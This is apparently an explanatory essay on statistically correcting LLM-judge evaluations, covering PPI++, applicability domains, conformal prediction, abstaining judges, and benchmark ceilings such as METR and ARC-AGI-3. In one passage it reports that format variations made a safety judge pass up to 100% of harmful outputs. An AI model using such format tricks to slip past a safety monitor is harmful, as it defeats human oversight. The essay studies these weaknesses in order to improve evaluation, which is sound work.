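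*ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. It counts violations that software can verify and uses a judge for others. It sensibly reports the uncorrected total as its main result and the corrected rate as a sensitivity analysis, so readers can see how much the result depends on the judge's assumed error rates.

### Labels from the model under test

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the experts instead of the judge. Experts label a random sample of the outputs under evaluation, and the judge's verdicts on the remaining outputs serve to adjust for the luck of the draw. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the formula for an improved version called PPI++:

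θ = h + λ · (r − s)

Here h is the share of the sample that the experts call harmful, s is the share of the sample that the judge flags, and r is the share of the remaining outputs that the judge flags.

Suppose the experts label 400 outputs and find 24 harmful (6%). The judge flags 42 of the same 400 (10.5%), but only 9.25% of the outputs the experts didn't label. The sample evidently contained more harmful-looking outputs than usual, so 6% is probably too high. PPI++ corrects for this by subtracting the difference between the judge's two rates, 1.25 percentage points, multiplied by a weight λ. It chooses the λ that makes the estimate vary least, about 0.46 for this judge, which gives 6% − 0.46 × 1.25% = 5.4%. For a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would stay near the experts' 6%.

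With a true rate of 5%, 400 randomly chosen expert labels and 10,000 further verdicts from the judge, the published variance formulas give these approximate margins of error:

| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | ±2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±2.7 |
| PPI with λ fixed at 1 | ±2.3 |
| PPI++ | ±1.7 |

In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge and using only the expert labels. It uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the information they contain about the harm rate. An evaluator who treated the estimated error rates as exact would report a margin of ±0.7 instead of ±2.7. With PPI++, the judge's 10,000 verdicts add about as much precision as 260 extra expert labels would, which is useful but not enough to replace experts.

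The Rogan-Gladen correction can still need fewer expert labels in the long run, because the evaluator can reuse the error rates for the next model, while PPI++ needs new labels each time. Suppose the chatbot's harm rate rises from 5% to 10%, so that the judge's reported rate rises from 9.25% to 13.5%. An evaluator who keeps the old labels and the old λ would estimate 5% + 0.46 × 4.25% = 7%. This is too low because the estimate is still based on the experts' labels of the old version's outputs.

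PPI++ would give the right answer from the old labels only if λ were 1/J, or about 1.18. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that PPI++ is then identical to the Rogan-Gladen correction, including its assumption that the judge's error rates still apply. PPI++ doesn't need that assumption with fresh labels. If the evaluator had used PPI++ with fresh labels when specificity fell to 0.93, the labeled sample would also have contained the extra false alarms, and they would have cancelled out.

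Collecting new human labels does not correct for bad labels among them. Guerdan and colleagues note that PPI, too, treats a single human label as the truth for each output.

### A correction that made the comparison worse

Fiedler tested these methods on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions and explained their reasoning. An LLM judge read the reasoning with the final letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The reference labels came from the benchmark's answer key. A random third of the questions were used for calibration and the rest for testing.

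In biology, Gemma got 76.6% of the test questions right and Qwen 71.8%, a true difference of +0.048, or 4.8 points. In mathematics the two were practically tied. With Mistral Large as the judge, the methods gave these estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| Method | Biology (truth: +4.8) | Mathematics (truth: +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
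| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, each model's own labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, half as many labels per model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, all labels for each model | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

A company that relied on the raw biology verdicts would have confidently picked the worse model, and the shared correction would have made it more confident in that choice.

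The judge approved 98.8% of Qwen's correct biology answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Fiedler's shared correction simulates a company that has labels for its current model but not for a new one, so it applied Qwen's error rates to both. This turned Gemma's raw score of 69.9% into a "corrected" 24.4%. When two models share the same error rates, the correction divides the raw difference by J (−12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33), so it can enlarge a wrong difference but can't change its sign.

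In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead. Because the judge is so weak, λ is small and the estimate depends mostly on the calibration questions, where Gemma's lead was apparently larger than on the test questions. That would be bad luck in one random split, not a sign that PPI++ generally overestimates. But three of the four PPI++ intervals for biology, counting those for a second judge, missed the true value, so their width isn't reliable either.

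The reference labels may explain some of the judge's poor performance. The judge's task was to assess the reasoning, but the answer key records only whether the final letter was correct. If Gemma reached the right letter through faulty reasoning and the judge rejected it, the study counted a reasonable verdict as an error. The judge's J might have been higher if it had been measured against labels from experts who read the reasoning.

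### What J can and cannot reveal

Fiedler gives a formula for the error that comes from using an old model's calibration on a new one. In the notation used above, with θ as the new model's true rate:

error = [θ · (change in Se) − (1 − θ) · (change in Sp)] / J

J here is the old value. In the chatbot example, specificity fell by 0.02, so the error was 0.95 × 0.02 / 0.85, or 2.2 points. With a J of 0.2, the same drop would have caused an error of 9.5 points.

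The correction divides by J because a weak judge compresses the differences between models. If J is 0.2, a true gap of 10 points appears as a gap of 2, and the correction multiplies it by 5 to restore it. This also multiplies random noise and calibration mistakes by 5. PPI++ with fresh labels avoids this problem because it gives a weak judge little weight.

Fiedler proposes two diagnostics, J for each model and ΔJ, the difference in J between the two models. Both clearly indicated a problem in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the interval for ΔJ was far from zero.

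In mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for ΔJ included zero (−0.25 to +0.02), but the shared correction still gave a wrong result with high confidence. So although a large ΔJ is a good reason not to share calibration, a small or uncertain ΔJ doesn't justify sharing it, especially when two models are nearly tied.

ΔJ can also miss differences in a judge's errors, because J adds sensitivity and specificity, so opposite changes cancel. This partly happened when Mistral Large judged engineering, another of Fiedler's subjects. Its specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen, but its sensitivity was 5.5 points higher, and the interval for ΔJ again included zero. The shared correction put Gemma ahead by 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Comparing specificity separately would have revealed the problem, because the interval for that difference excluded zero.

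A correct difference between models doesn't prove that the judge works, either. In law, the judge Mistral Large had a J below 0.2 for both models. Its raw verdicts put their accuracy at 72% and 70%, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. The difference came out almost exactly right because both scores were too high by the same amount.

J cannot show whether the reference labels are wrong or whether the judge's errors have changed since they were measured. Calculating ΔJ also requires labels for both models, so much of the labeling effort that shared calibration would save is still needed. Fiedler suggests sharing calibration in later evaluations once the error rates have proved stable for a particular judge and set of models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) is more cautious, warning that error rates cannot in general be carried over from one agent to another because they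 can depend on what the judge reads. It recommends correcting only where the calibration set covers the outputs being judged.

### Which outputs to label

The same paper recommends auditing a random sample in which every output has a known chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, so auditors can use the judge to help choose which outputs experts should review, even if nobody trusts its verdicts.

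In the example with 10,000 outputs, the experts could read 200 of the 925 that the judge flagged and 200 of the 9,075 that it cleared. Suppose 49% of the first group and 0.5% of the second turn out to be harmful. The evaluator weights each share by the size of its pile:

0.0925 × 49% + 0.9075 × 0.5% = 5.0%

The margin of error is about ±1.1 points, compared with ±1.7 for PPI++ with 400 labels chosen purely at random. The calculation doesn't assume anything about the judge's error rates on other models, and it avoids verification bias because the experts read from both piles.

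The estimate is least reliable for the large unflagged pile. If the experts find nothing harmful among their 200 outputs from it, as many as 1.5% of the pile, about 135 outputs, could still be harmful. An evaluator worried about missed harm should therefore have the experts label more unflagged outputs and fewer flagged ones, even though most of the unflagged outputs will be harmless.

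## The applicability domain of a classifier

The experts read from both piles and learn how often the judge is wrong about one chatbot's answers. The company also wants to rely on the judge next year, for a new version of the chatbot, and for patients who write in Farsi. It can rely on the judge only within the judge's applicability domain, the range of inputs and conditions for which its reliability is known.

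Suppose experts have checked the judge on English answers, where it catches 90% of the unsafe ones, and on Farsi answers, where it catches 60%. If the company needs a sensitivity of at least 85%, the domain includes English and excludes Farsi, where the judge's reliability is known but too low. The domain also excludes German, where the judge may be excellent but nobody has checked it. A domain therefore needs both a description of the outputs and an error rate measured on outputs that fit the description.

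### Familiar, confident or reliable

A classifier's applicability domain can differ from its training set, though people often equate the two. A QSAR model's domain usually covers the molecules it was trained on and similar ones, but it can exclude some training molecules if the model predicts them poorly, and it can extend further if later tests go well. The difference can be large for an LLM judge, which may have been trained on millions of pages of Farsi and still be poor at grading medical advice in Farsi.

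A confidence score is an instrument's estimate of how likely a verdict is to be right, and that estimate can be wrong. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, asked GPT-4 Turbo which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Its verdicts matched the human majority 72% of the time, but its confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, mostly because the confidence was too high. When asked to state its confidence as a number, the model gave a right verdict a higher number than a wrong one only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Keeping only the confident verdicts would therefore have removed few of the mistakes.

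Software that detects unusual inputs to a classifier measures how much a new output differs from earlier ones, not how hard it is to judge. An answer written entirely in capital letters may be easy to judge, while an ordinary-looking paragraph with a misplaced decimal point in the dose may be very hard. Unusual outputs are a reason to suspect that the classifier's error rate has changed, but only labelled examples can confirm it.

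### Drawing a boundary with numbers

Chemists have tried many ways to define a domain, and the OECD doesn't prescribe one. Most methods compare a new molecule's descriptors with those of the training molecules. Outsiders seldom know what an LLM judge was trained on, so they have to compare new outputs with the calibration set instead, which consists of the outputs that have both an expert's label and the judge's verdict.

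The simplest method is to record the lowest and highest values of each descriptor and accept any input whose values all fall within those ranges. This fails when the values occur only in certain combinations. If the calibration set consists of short medical answers and long legal ones, a long medical answer is within range on both length and subject, even though the set contains none.

Leverage measures how far a case lies from the centre of the set, relative to how spread out the set is. With a single descriptor x, the formula is

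h = 1/n + (x − m)² / S

Here n is the number of calibration cases, m is their mean, and S is the sum of their squared deviations from the mean. Suppose the company has 20 calibration answers and describes each only by its length in hundreds of words. The mean is 2 and S is 20. The average leverage of the 20 answers is then 0.10, and modellers commonly put the warning limit at three times the average, here 0.30. For new answers of 300 and 500 words, the leverage is:

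- 300 words: 1/20 + (3 − 2)²/20 = 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10
- 500 words: 1/20 + (5 − 2)²/20 = 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50

The 300-word answer is comfortably inside the limit and the 500-word answer is outside. The boundary falls at about 424 words.

But a 300-word answer in Farsi or about chemotherapy also has a leverage of 0.10, even if all 20 calibration answers were in English and about coughs and colds. An empty answer also passes, with a leverage of 0.25. Adding a descriptor for language, with 0 for English and 1 for Farsi, doesn't help because all 20 calibration answers have the value 0. S is therefore zero for that descriptor, and the formula would have to divide by zero. The company needs a plain rule instead, such as excluding every language missing from the calibration set.

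Leverage also comes from linear regression, where predictions become less certain as leverage rises. An LLM judge isn't a linear regression, so high leverage only suggests that its judgments are less certain.

Another approach is to measure the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbours in the set. For text, software can turn each answer into a long list of numbers so that answers with similar content end up close together. But it is hard to decide what counts as similar. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" are near neighbours by almost any general measure, but one may be fatal. The OECD warns of the same problem with molecules, because a fragment that is very important for one property may not matter for another.

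Density methods measure how many known cases lie near a new one, so they can find gaps that range methods miss, but they need a lot of data. If an evaluator divides each of five descriptors into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations, and 500 labelled outputs leave at least 99.5% of them empty.

### Exclusion lists and local accuracy

Developers sometimes just list the classes of chemicals on which their model fails. According to the OECD, an assessor should normally reject a prediction for a substance outside the permitted classes, even if all its numerical descriptors are within range. A judge's developer could likewise write "do not use for poetry or for answers containing code". Such a list is easy to apply, but it contains only the failures somebody has already noticed.

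The assessor can more directly check local accuracy, which is how often the model was right about similar cases, as in the European Chemicals Agency's example of the amines. The OECD gives more weight to similar substances that were not in the training set, since predicting those is closer to how the model will be used. Good results on them can justify accepting a prediction for a substance formally outside the domain, for instance if no data on its chemical family were available when the developers set the boundary.

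This method's weakness is that it relies on a small number of similar cases. If a judge was right about all five of the most similar answers, its true accuracy on such answers could still be as low as 55%. The method also shares the problem of defining similarity.

With so many methods available, two careful developers can draw quite different boundaries. *A Statistical Exploration of QSAR Models in Cancer Risk Assessment* (2025) compared the domains of several cancer models on 35 pesticide substances and found little overlap. Substances inside the domain of one company's rodent models tended to fall outside that of another company's male-mouse model. The sample is too small to show which boundaries were better, but the disagreement shows that "in domain" means little unless developers explain how they drew the boundary.

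Several of these models were more likely to predict that a substance causes cancer if it was outside their domain. Discarding the out-of-domain predictions would therefore have removed a disproportionate share of the positive ones. The same could happen in AI if harmful outputs tend to be unusual.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a company has 99 outputs that experts have labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and a classifier that gives each label a probability. Each output's strangeness score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The company takes the 90th smallest score as a cutoff, say 0.7.

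For a new output, the company keeps every label whose strangeness is at most 0.7, which means every label with a probability of at least 30%. If the classifier gives "safe" 95%, the set contains only "safe". If it gives "safe" 60% and "unsafe" 40%, the set contains both, so the company has to ask a person.

The guarantee holds because, if the new output comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct label. The guarantee also holds for a bad classifier, but such a classifier returns both labels most of the time, which makes it useless in practice.

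The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold even when the model fails on the cases that matter most. *Concepts and Applications of Conformal Prediction in Computational Drug Discovery* (Cortés-Ciriano and Bender, 2019) gives an example with a protein called hERG. Drugs that block this protein can disturb the heartbeat. At a confidence level of 80%, a version of the method that sorts predictions into reliable and unreliable marked 1,242 predictions as reliable, and 98% of them were correct. But only 28 of the 1,242 were for compounds that strongly block hERG, and the model labelled 24 of those compounds inactive.

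The remedy is to calibrate each class separately, with one ranking for active compounds and another for inactive ones. At the same confidence level, the sets then contained the right label for 77% of the active compounds and 81% of the inactive ones. Safety evaluators face the same imbalance because harmful outputs are usually rare. They can also calibrate each class separately if they have enough harmful examples to rank.

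### Breadth, accuracy and borderline cases

As with QSAR models, a narrower domain usually means higher accuracy. Suppose experts have checked a judge on 800 answers:

| Answers | Number | Judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| English, under 400 words | 400 | 96% |
| English, 400 words or more | 300 | 88% |
| Farsi | 100 | 70% |

The developer could truthfully advertise 96% accuracy for short English answers, 93% for all English answers, or 90% for all answers. The 90% figure is the least useful to a clinic whose patients write in Farsi, because seven out of eight answers it covers are in English. The developer can fairly claim 96% provided they set the boundary for short English answers before seeing the results. If they tried dozens of boundaries and kept the one with the highest accuracy, part of that accuracy is due to chance.

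The best width for the domain depends on the user. A regulator who must decide about every chemical on the market may prefer a broad domain with modest accuracy, while someone deciding on a single medicine may want a narrow one. Publishing the full table rather than just one of the three figures lets each user choose.

The OECD distinguishes substances that are clearly outside the domain from those that are near the boundary or can't be placed on either side. If a substance is clearly outside, assessors should stop unless they have a good reason to continue, for example because a laboratory cannot test the substance and the regulation still requires a number. If it is borderline, they assess the reliability of that particular prediction, using evidence such as local accuracy, to decide whether to accept it. For the judge in the table, a 430-word English answer that quotes two sentences of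 Farsi would be borderline. The evaluator could check how the judge did on other long or mixed-language answers, and might then accept its verdict for a monthly trend but not for deciding whether to show the answer to a patient.

### When "no alert" means that the model doesn't know

A model that works from a list of dangerous fragments misses any that aren't on the list. If it raises no alert for a molecule, the user can't tell whether the molecule is harmless or the list doesn't cover it. The user also has no fragment to check, as they would after a "harmful" verdict.

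A safety classifier has the same weakness. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a test by Mozilla.ai of classifiers that check chatbots' answers against a policy, gives an example. Advising somebody to contact their country's embassy looks harmless under any general safety policy, but for a political refugee it can lead to persecution or arrest. A classifier that covers only weapons, drugs and abuse would pass this advice, so the lack of a flag would not be evidence that the advice is safe.

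With a rule-based model, an assessor can check every part of the molecule against a list of the parts the model covers. Nobody can get such a list from an LLM judge, but an evaluator can write a few clearly harmful answers for each hazard in the policy and mix them in with the real ones. If the judge misses the planted embassy advice, its "safe" verdicts are not evidence about that hazard, and the domain statement should leave the hazard out.

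### What a domain statement for a judge should contain

For a molecule, the OECD mentions structure, numerical properties, mechanism and metabolism as aspects of the domain. The following dimensions would be a reasonable counterpart for an LLM judge:

| Dimension | Example for the health chatbot's judge |
|---|---|
| Language | Answers in English, with grading instructions in English |
| Subject | Common illnesses and non-prescription medicines; not pregnancy or mental health |
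| Source model | Versions 3 and 4 of the company's chatbot |
| Length and format | Single replies of 50 to 400 words, without tables or images |
| Safety policy | The March 2026 policy, under which omitting advice to go to hospital is unsafe |
| Date | Labels from September 2026, for one fixed version of the judge |

The statement should also give the sensitivity and specificity, and the number of labels used to estimate them. It should list the combinations that the experts checked, because three options on each of six dimensions make 729 combinations, and nobody will label examples of them all.

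Subject matter is on the list partly because a judge needs some skill at the task it marks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) argues that a model's performance on a task may affect its validity as a judge of that task, so a model weak at pharmacology may judge pharmacological advice poorly. *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) reports that in JUDGE-BENCH, a large comparison of LLM judges with human annotators, agreement varied widely across tasks and models.

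An output's format can strongly affect how a classifier labels it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* cites an experiment in which simple variations in format made a safety judge classify up to 100% of harmful outputs as harmless. The source model matters too, as Fiedler's comparison of Gemma and Qwen showed.

The date is there because the other entries become outdated even when nobody edits them. A provider may update the judge without changing its name, and patients start asking about medicines that did not exist when the experts labeled the data.

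### The same judge in another language or subject

The clearest recent evidence on language and subject comes from *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026), which tested six judges. The researchers collected 356 questions and had GPT-4o mini answer them. Of these questions, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people, such as whom to hire, and 56 were about violence, crime and similar subjects. The researchers translated all the questions and answers into five languages with Google Translate, and asked each judge whether each answer was safe.

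On the English answers about violence, the judges gave the same verdict 92% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). On the advice, they gave the same verdict 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, no better than chance. Much of the disagreement came from one judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that an AI shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. GPT-4o mini called all of it safe. Either position could be a reasonable safety policy, and the choice was left to the judges. A domain statement that names the policy would show users which verdicts to expect.

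Individual judges also changed their verdicts when only the language changed. Their consistency in judging safety across the six languages, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 on advice and from 0.37 to 0.80 on violence. Every judge with a score for both topics was more consistent on violence. A low alpha doesn't always mean that a judge's verdicts changed often. Command A's verdicts on advice matched 98.7% of the time, but it scored only 0.09 because it gave nearly every answer the same label, and agreement of that kind raises alpha very little.

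The result for Haiku is more informative, because its verdicts on the same advice in different languages matched only 80% of the time. The study had no reference labels, so it cannot show which verdicts were right. But if a translation is faithful and the judge calls the answer safe in one language and unsafe in the other, at least one of the two verdicts must be wrong. If all the translations were faithful, mismatches in 20% of pairs would mean that at least 10% of the verdicts were wrong. However, machine translation probably changed the meaning of some answers and so caused some of the mismatches.

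The researchers read some of the verdicts of another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that it was better at detecting appropriate content than omissions. In one case it labelled a Hindi answer unsafe for lacking a warning, but labelled the English original safe even though the original lacked the same warning.

Mozilla.ai's test had a human reference, but it came from a single rater, who was also one of the authors. The team wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, in English and Farsi, and had three chatbots answer them. One of the classifiers, FlowJudge, rated the answers from 1 to 5. The human rater gave the answers of one chatbot, Mistral Small, an average of 4.10 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. FlowJudge, using the English policy, gave them averages of 4.20 and 4.65. It rated the Farsi answers higher than the English ones, while the human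 rated them lower. The same reversal occurred for GPT-4o.

The team also translated the policy while keeping the answers the same. This changed the score from another classifier, Glider, by at least 2 points on a five-point scale in 78 of 180 cases. FlowJudge's score changed that much in only 3 cases, but the team suspects this reflects its general leniency, since a judge that gives almost everything a high score will do so in any language. The team ran Glider and FlowJudge only once each, so some of Glider's changes may be random. Even so, a domain statement needs a separate entry for the language of the grading instructions.

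### Judges that decline to answer

Jung and colleagues developed a procedure for identifying outputs that a judge is likely to get wrong, so that people can evaluate them instead. The judge gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the human majority, and the procedure finds a threshold that is statistically guaranteed to meet it.

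To do this, it uses a calibration set of about 500 comparisons that people have labelled. It starts from a very high threshold, at which the judge hardly ever answers, and lowers it step by step. At each step, it counts how often the judge's verdicts disagree with the human ones and calculates the highest true disagreement rate reasonably compatible with that count. It stops before this upper limit exceeds 10%. For instance, if the judge answers 200 comparisons, it can disagree with the human labels on at most 14 (7%), because 15 disagreements would put the upper limit above 10%.

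This safety margin makes a large difference. Jung and colleagues tested the procedure on comparisons of summaries, using 1,000 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. When they left out the margin and chose the threshold at which GPT-4 Turbo's disagreement on the calibration set was just under 10%, disagreement on the test set stayed within the 10% target in only 47.5% of the runs. With the margin, their full system met the target in 90.8% of runs, close to the 90% it was designed for, but it answered only 55.7% of the comparisons.

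The full system starts with a small, cheap model and passes a comparison to a stronger one only if the first model's confidence is too low. It also uses a better measure of confidence. Each model judges the comparison several times, each time after seeing a few examples of human preferences, and its confidence is the average probability it gives to the winning answer. In the earlier test, this cut GPT-4 Turbo's gap between confidence and accuracy from 22 points to about 10. On chatbot conversations, with a target of 85% agreement with people, the system answered 63.2% of the comparisons and met the target in 91% of runs. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people about 78% of the time when it had to answer every comparison. Today's judges are much stronger and would presumably abstain less.

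Later methods can give the user more than a verdict or an abstention. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), the judge first produces a shortlist that very probably contains the answer people prefer. It then picks one answer if a statistical test supports the choice, and otherwise abstains or passes the decision on. The confidence measure is still a weak point. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) notes that existing measures for LLM judges are often biased, unstable or overconfident, or require a lot of computation. The guarantee still holds with a poor measure, but the judge abstains more often.

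Leaving out the outputs on which a judge abstains can distort a model's overall score. Suppose a judge answers for 630 of 1,000 outputs and correctly finds 3% of them harmful. Experts then read the other 370 and find 12% harmful. The harm rate across all 1,000 outputs is 6.3%, more than double the 3% from the judge's verdicts alone. Jung and colleagues found that people also disagreed more about the comparisons on which their system abstained, so the abstentions are not a random sample.

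### A guarantee that assumes the domain

All of these guarantees assume that the new outputs resemble the calibration outputs. Jung and colleagues assume that the calibration cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same population. Conformal prediction needs slightly less, only that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. That resemblance is a claim about the domain, and the guarantee can't establish it. If the calibration set was in English, a guarantee of 90% agreement doesn't cover outputs in Farsi.

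The assumption can fail in ordinary use. Cortés-Ciriano and Bender describe conformal models that were calibrated on inactive molecules and fell below their nominal coverage on active ones. A drug company would use a model this way, because it searches for a molecule that works using results from many that failed. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which calculates conformal intervals for judges' scores, calls such changes in the data an open question.

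A guarantee sometimes holds even when the chatbots being judged change. Jung and colleagues split their chatbot conversations so that no chatbot appeared in both the calibration and test sets. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs and abstained only slightly more often. This is encouraging for using a judge on new models, but only the chatbots had changed. The questions still came from the same website's users, and people still compared two answers at a time. Fiedler's judge of reasoning did fail when the model changed, so success with one kind of verdict doesn't ensure success with others.

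Changing the task is harder. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *CS-WCP*, calibrated eight open judges on one kind of task and tested them on another, across 336 combinations. Standard conformal sets designed to contain the right label 90% of the time did so 88.2% of the time on average, but the rate was below 90% in 128 of the combinations. Some of these shortfalls will be due to chance, because each test set was finite, but an average so near the target can hide serious failures in particular combinations.

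The paper's own method sorts outputs into groups, estimates how the proportions of the groups have changed, and widens the sets to allow for the uncertainty. It raised the average to 96.2% and cut the shortfalls to 48. However, there were only two possible labels, and the sets contained 1.87 labels on average, so at least 87% of the sets included both labels and didn't narrow down the answer. Applying a stricter setting to an existing method did about as well.

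Shihab and Afrin also prove that no method can avoid this drawback without some assumption about how the new labels relate to the outputs. Suppose the experts' labels in the new setting were no better than coin tosses. A set with both labels would always contain the right one, and a set with one label would contain it half the time, so sets averaging s labels would contain it s/2 of the time. For that to be 90% of the time, s must be at least 1.8. A guarantee that holds in every possible setting must hold in this one too, and unlabelled outputs are not enough to determine which setting applies. A method with such a guarantee must therefore return at least 1.8 labels on average in every setting, which a program could do without reading the outputs.

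So a company that wants to extend its judge to Farsi has to pay for some Farsi labels. A small number can be enough to reject the extension, but approving it takes more. Suppose the company requires a sensitivity of at least 85%, and experts find 30 unsafe Farsi answers. If the judge catches 15, its sensitivity is very probably below 70%, and the company can reject the extension at once. If it catches 27, the estimate is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from about 73% to 98%, so the company has to keep labelling.

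## The conditions under which a benchmark score can be read

Like a classifier, a benchmark has an applicability domain, but a benchmark's domain has to describe models and test conditions rather than outputs. It covers how capable the model is, what kind of system it is, what software connects it to the tasks, and when the test takes place. A benchmark used outside its domain still produces a score, and readers can't tell from the score alone that it was used there.

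### Tasks that are too easy or too hard

A benchmark can't separate two models that both solve every task (a ceiling effect) or both fail every task (a floor effect). It becomes less able to separate models well before their scores reach 100% or 0%.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 equally difficult tasks, and success follows the single-ability curve that Desai and colleagues used. Each extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success on a task by about 2.7.

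| Tasks solved | 95% interval for the pass rate | Estimated ability | 95% interval for ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% to 60% | 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |
| 90 | 82% to 95% | 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.0 |
| 98 | 93% to 99.8% | 3.9 | 2.6 to 6.0 |
| 100 | 96% to 100% | no finite estimate | 3.3 upwards |

Near 100%, the interval for ability becomes four times as wide, even though the interval for the pass rate shrinks from 20 points to 7. Solving one more task out of 100 raises the estimated ability by 0.04 for a model that solved 50 and by 0.7 for a model that solved 98. The second estimate depends on only two failures, so a single faulty answer key could affect it more than a real improvement would. The same happens near 0%, with the signs reversed.

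Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games for AI agents, started near zero in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports 0.37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 0.26% for GPT-5.4 and 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6. The next Claude model, Opus 4.7, scored 0.18%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark. That drop is not enough to conclude that Anthropic's model had got worse. ARC Prize learned more from reviewing 160 recorded attempts and the reasoning that accompanied them than from the scores.

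### METR's time horizon

METR measures models with tasks that range from a second of human work to more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The AI agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. With the lengths on a logarithmic scale, the curve is

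P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and β is 1, the model has a 50% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a 4-hour one, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. It applies mainly to software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter.

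In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. By February, METR considered the larger collection nearly saturated. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

The formula shows why. For 30 tasks of 16 hours each, with β set to 1, it predicts about 10 successes for a model with a horizon of 8 hours, 15 for 16 hours, 24 for 60 hours and 26 for 120 hours. Luck alone can easily change the count by three, which is more than the difference between the last two predictions. Only longer tasks, which the model often fails, could distinguish those two horizons, and METR had none over 30 hours.

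METR's intervals have often reached a factor of two in each direction. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in April that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks.

Even this interval leaves out some uncertainty. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. In March it corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because all of them attempt the same tasks, but METR sees little reason to care whether a new model's horizon is 10% or 20% above the last one's.

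Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the ceiling exists only because METR asks for 50% success, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of headroom at 80% or 95%. He is right, and the 80% horizon better suits users who need reliable work, but it depends heavily on the slope of the curve. In the example above, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 would cut the 80% horizon from 4 hours to 1 while the 50% horizon stayed at 16. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could then determine the result.

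METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the open-ended tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The update therefore extends the top of the measurable range, but every model scored zero on this task, and a count of useful designs can't distinguish a model that nearly produced one from a model that was nowhere close.

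### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

By September, ARC-AGI-3 had gone from too hard to too easy, at least under one set-up. An agent enters a game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score on each level is

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An agent that needs twice as many actions as that person gets 25% for the level, so finishing every game isn't enough for a perfect score. People can solve all the games, yet OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public ones.

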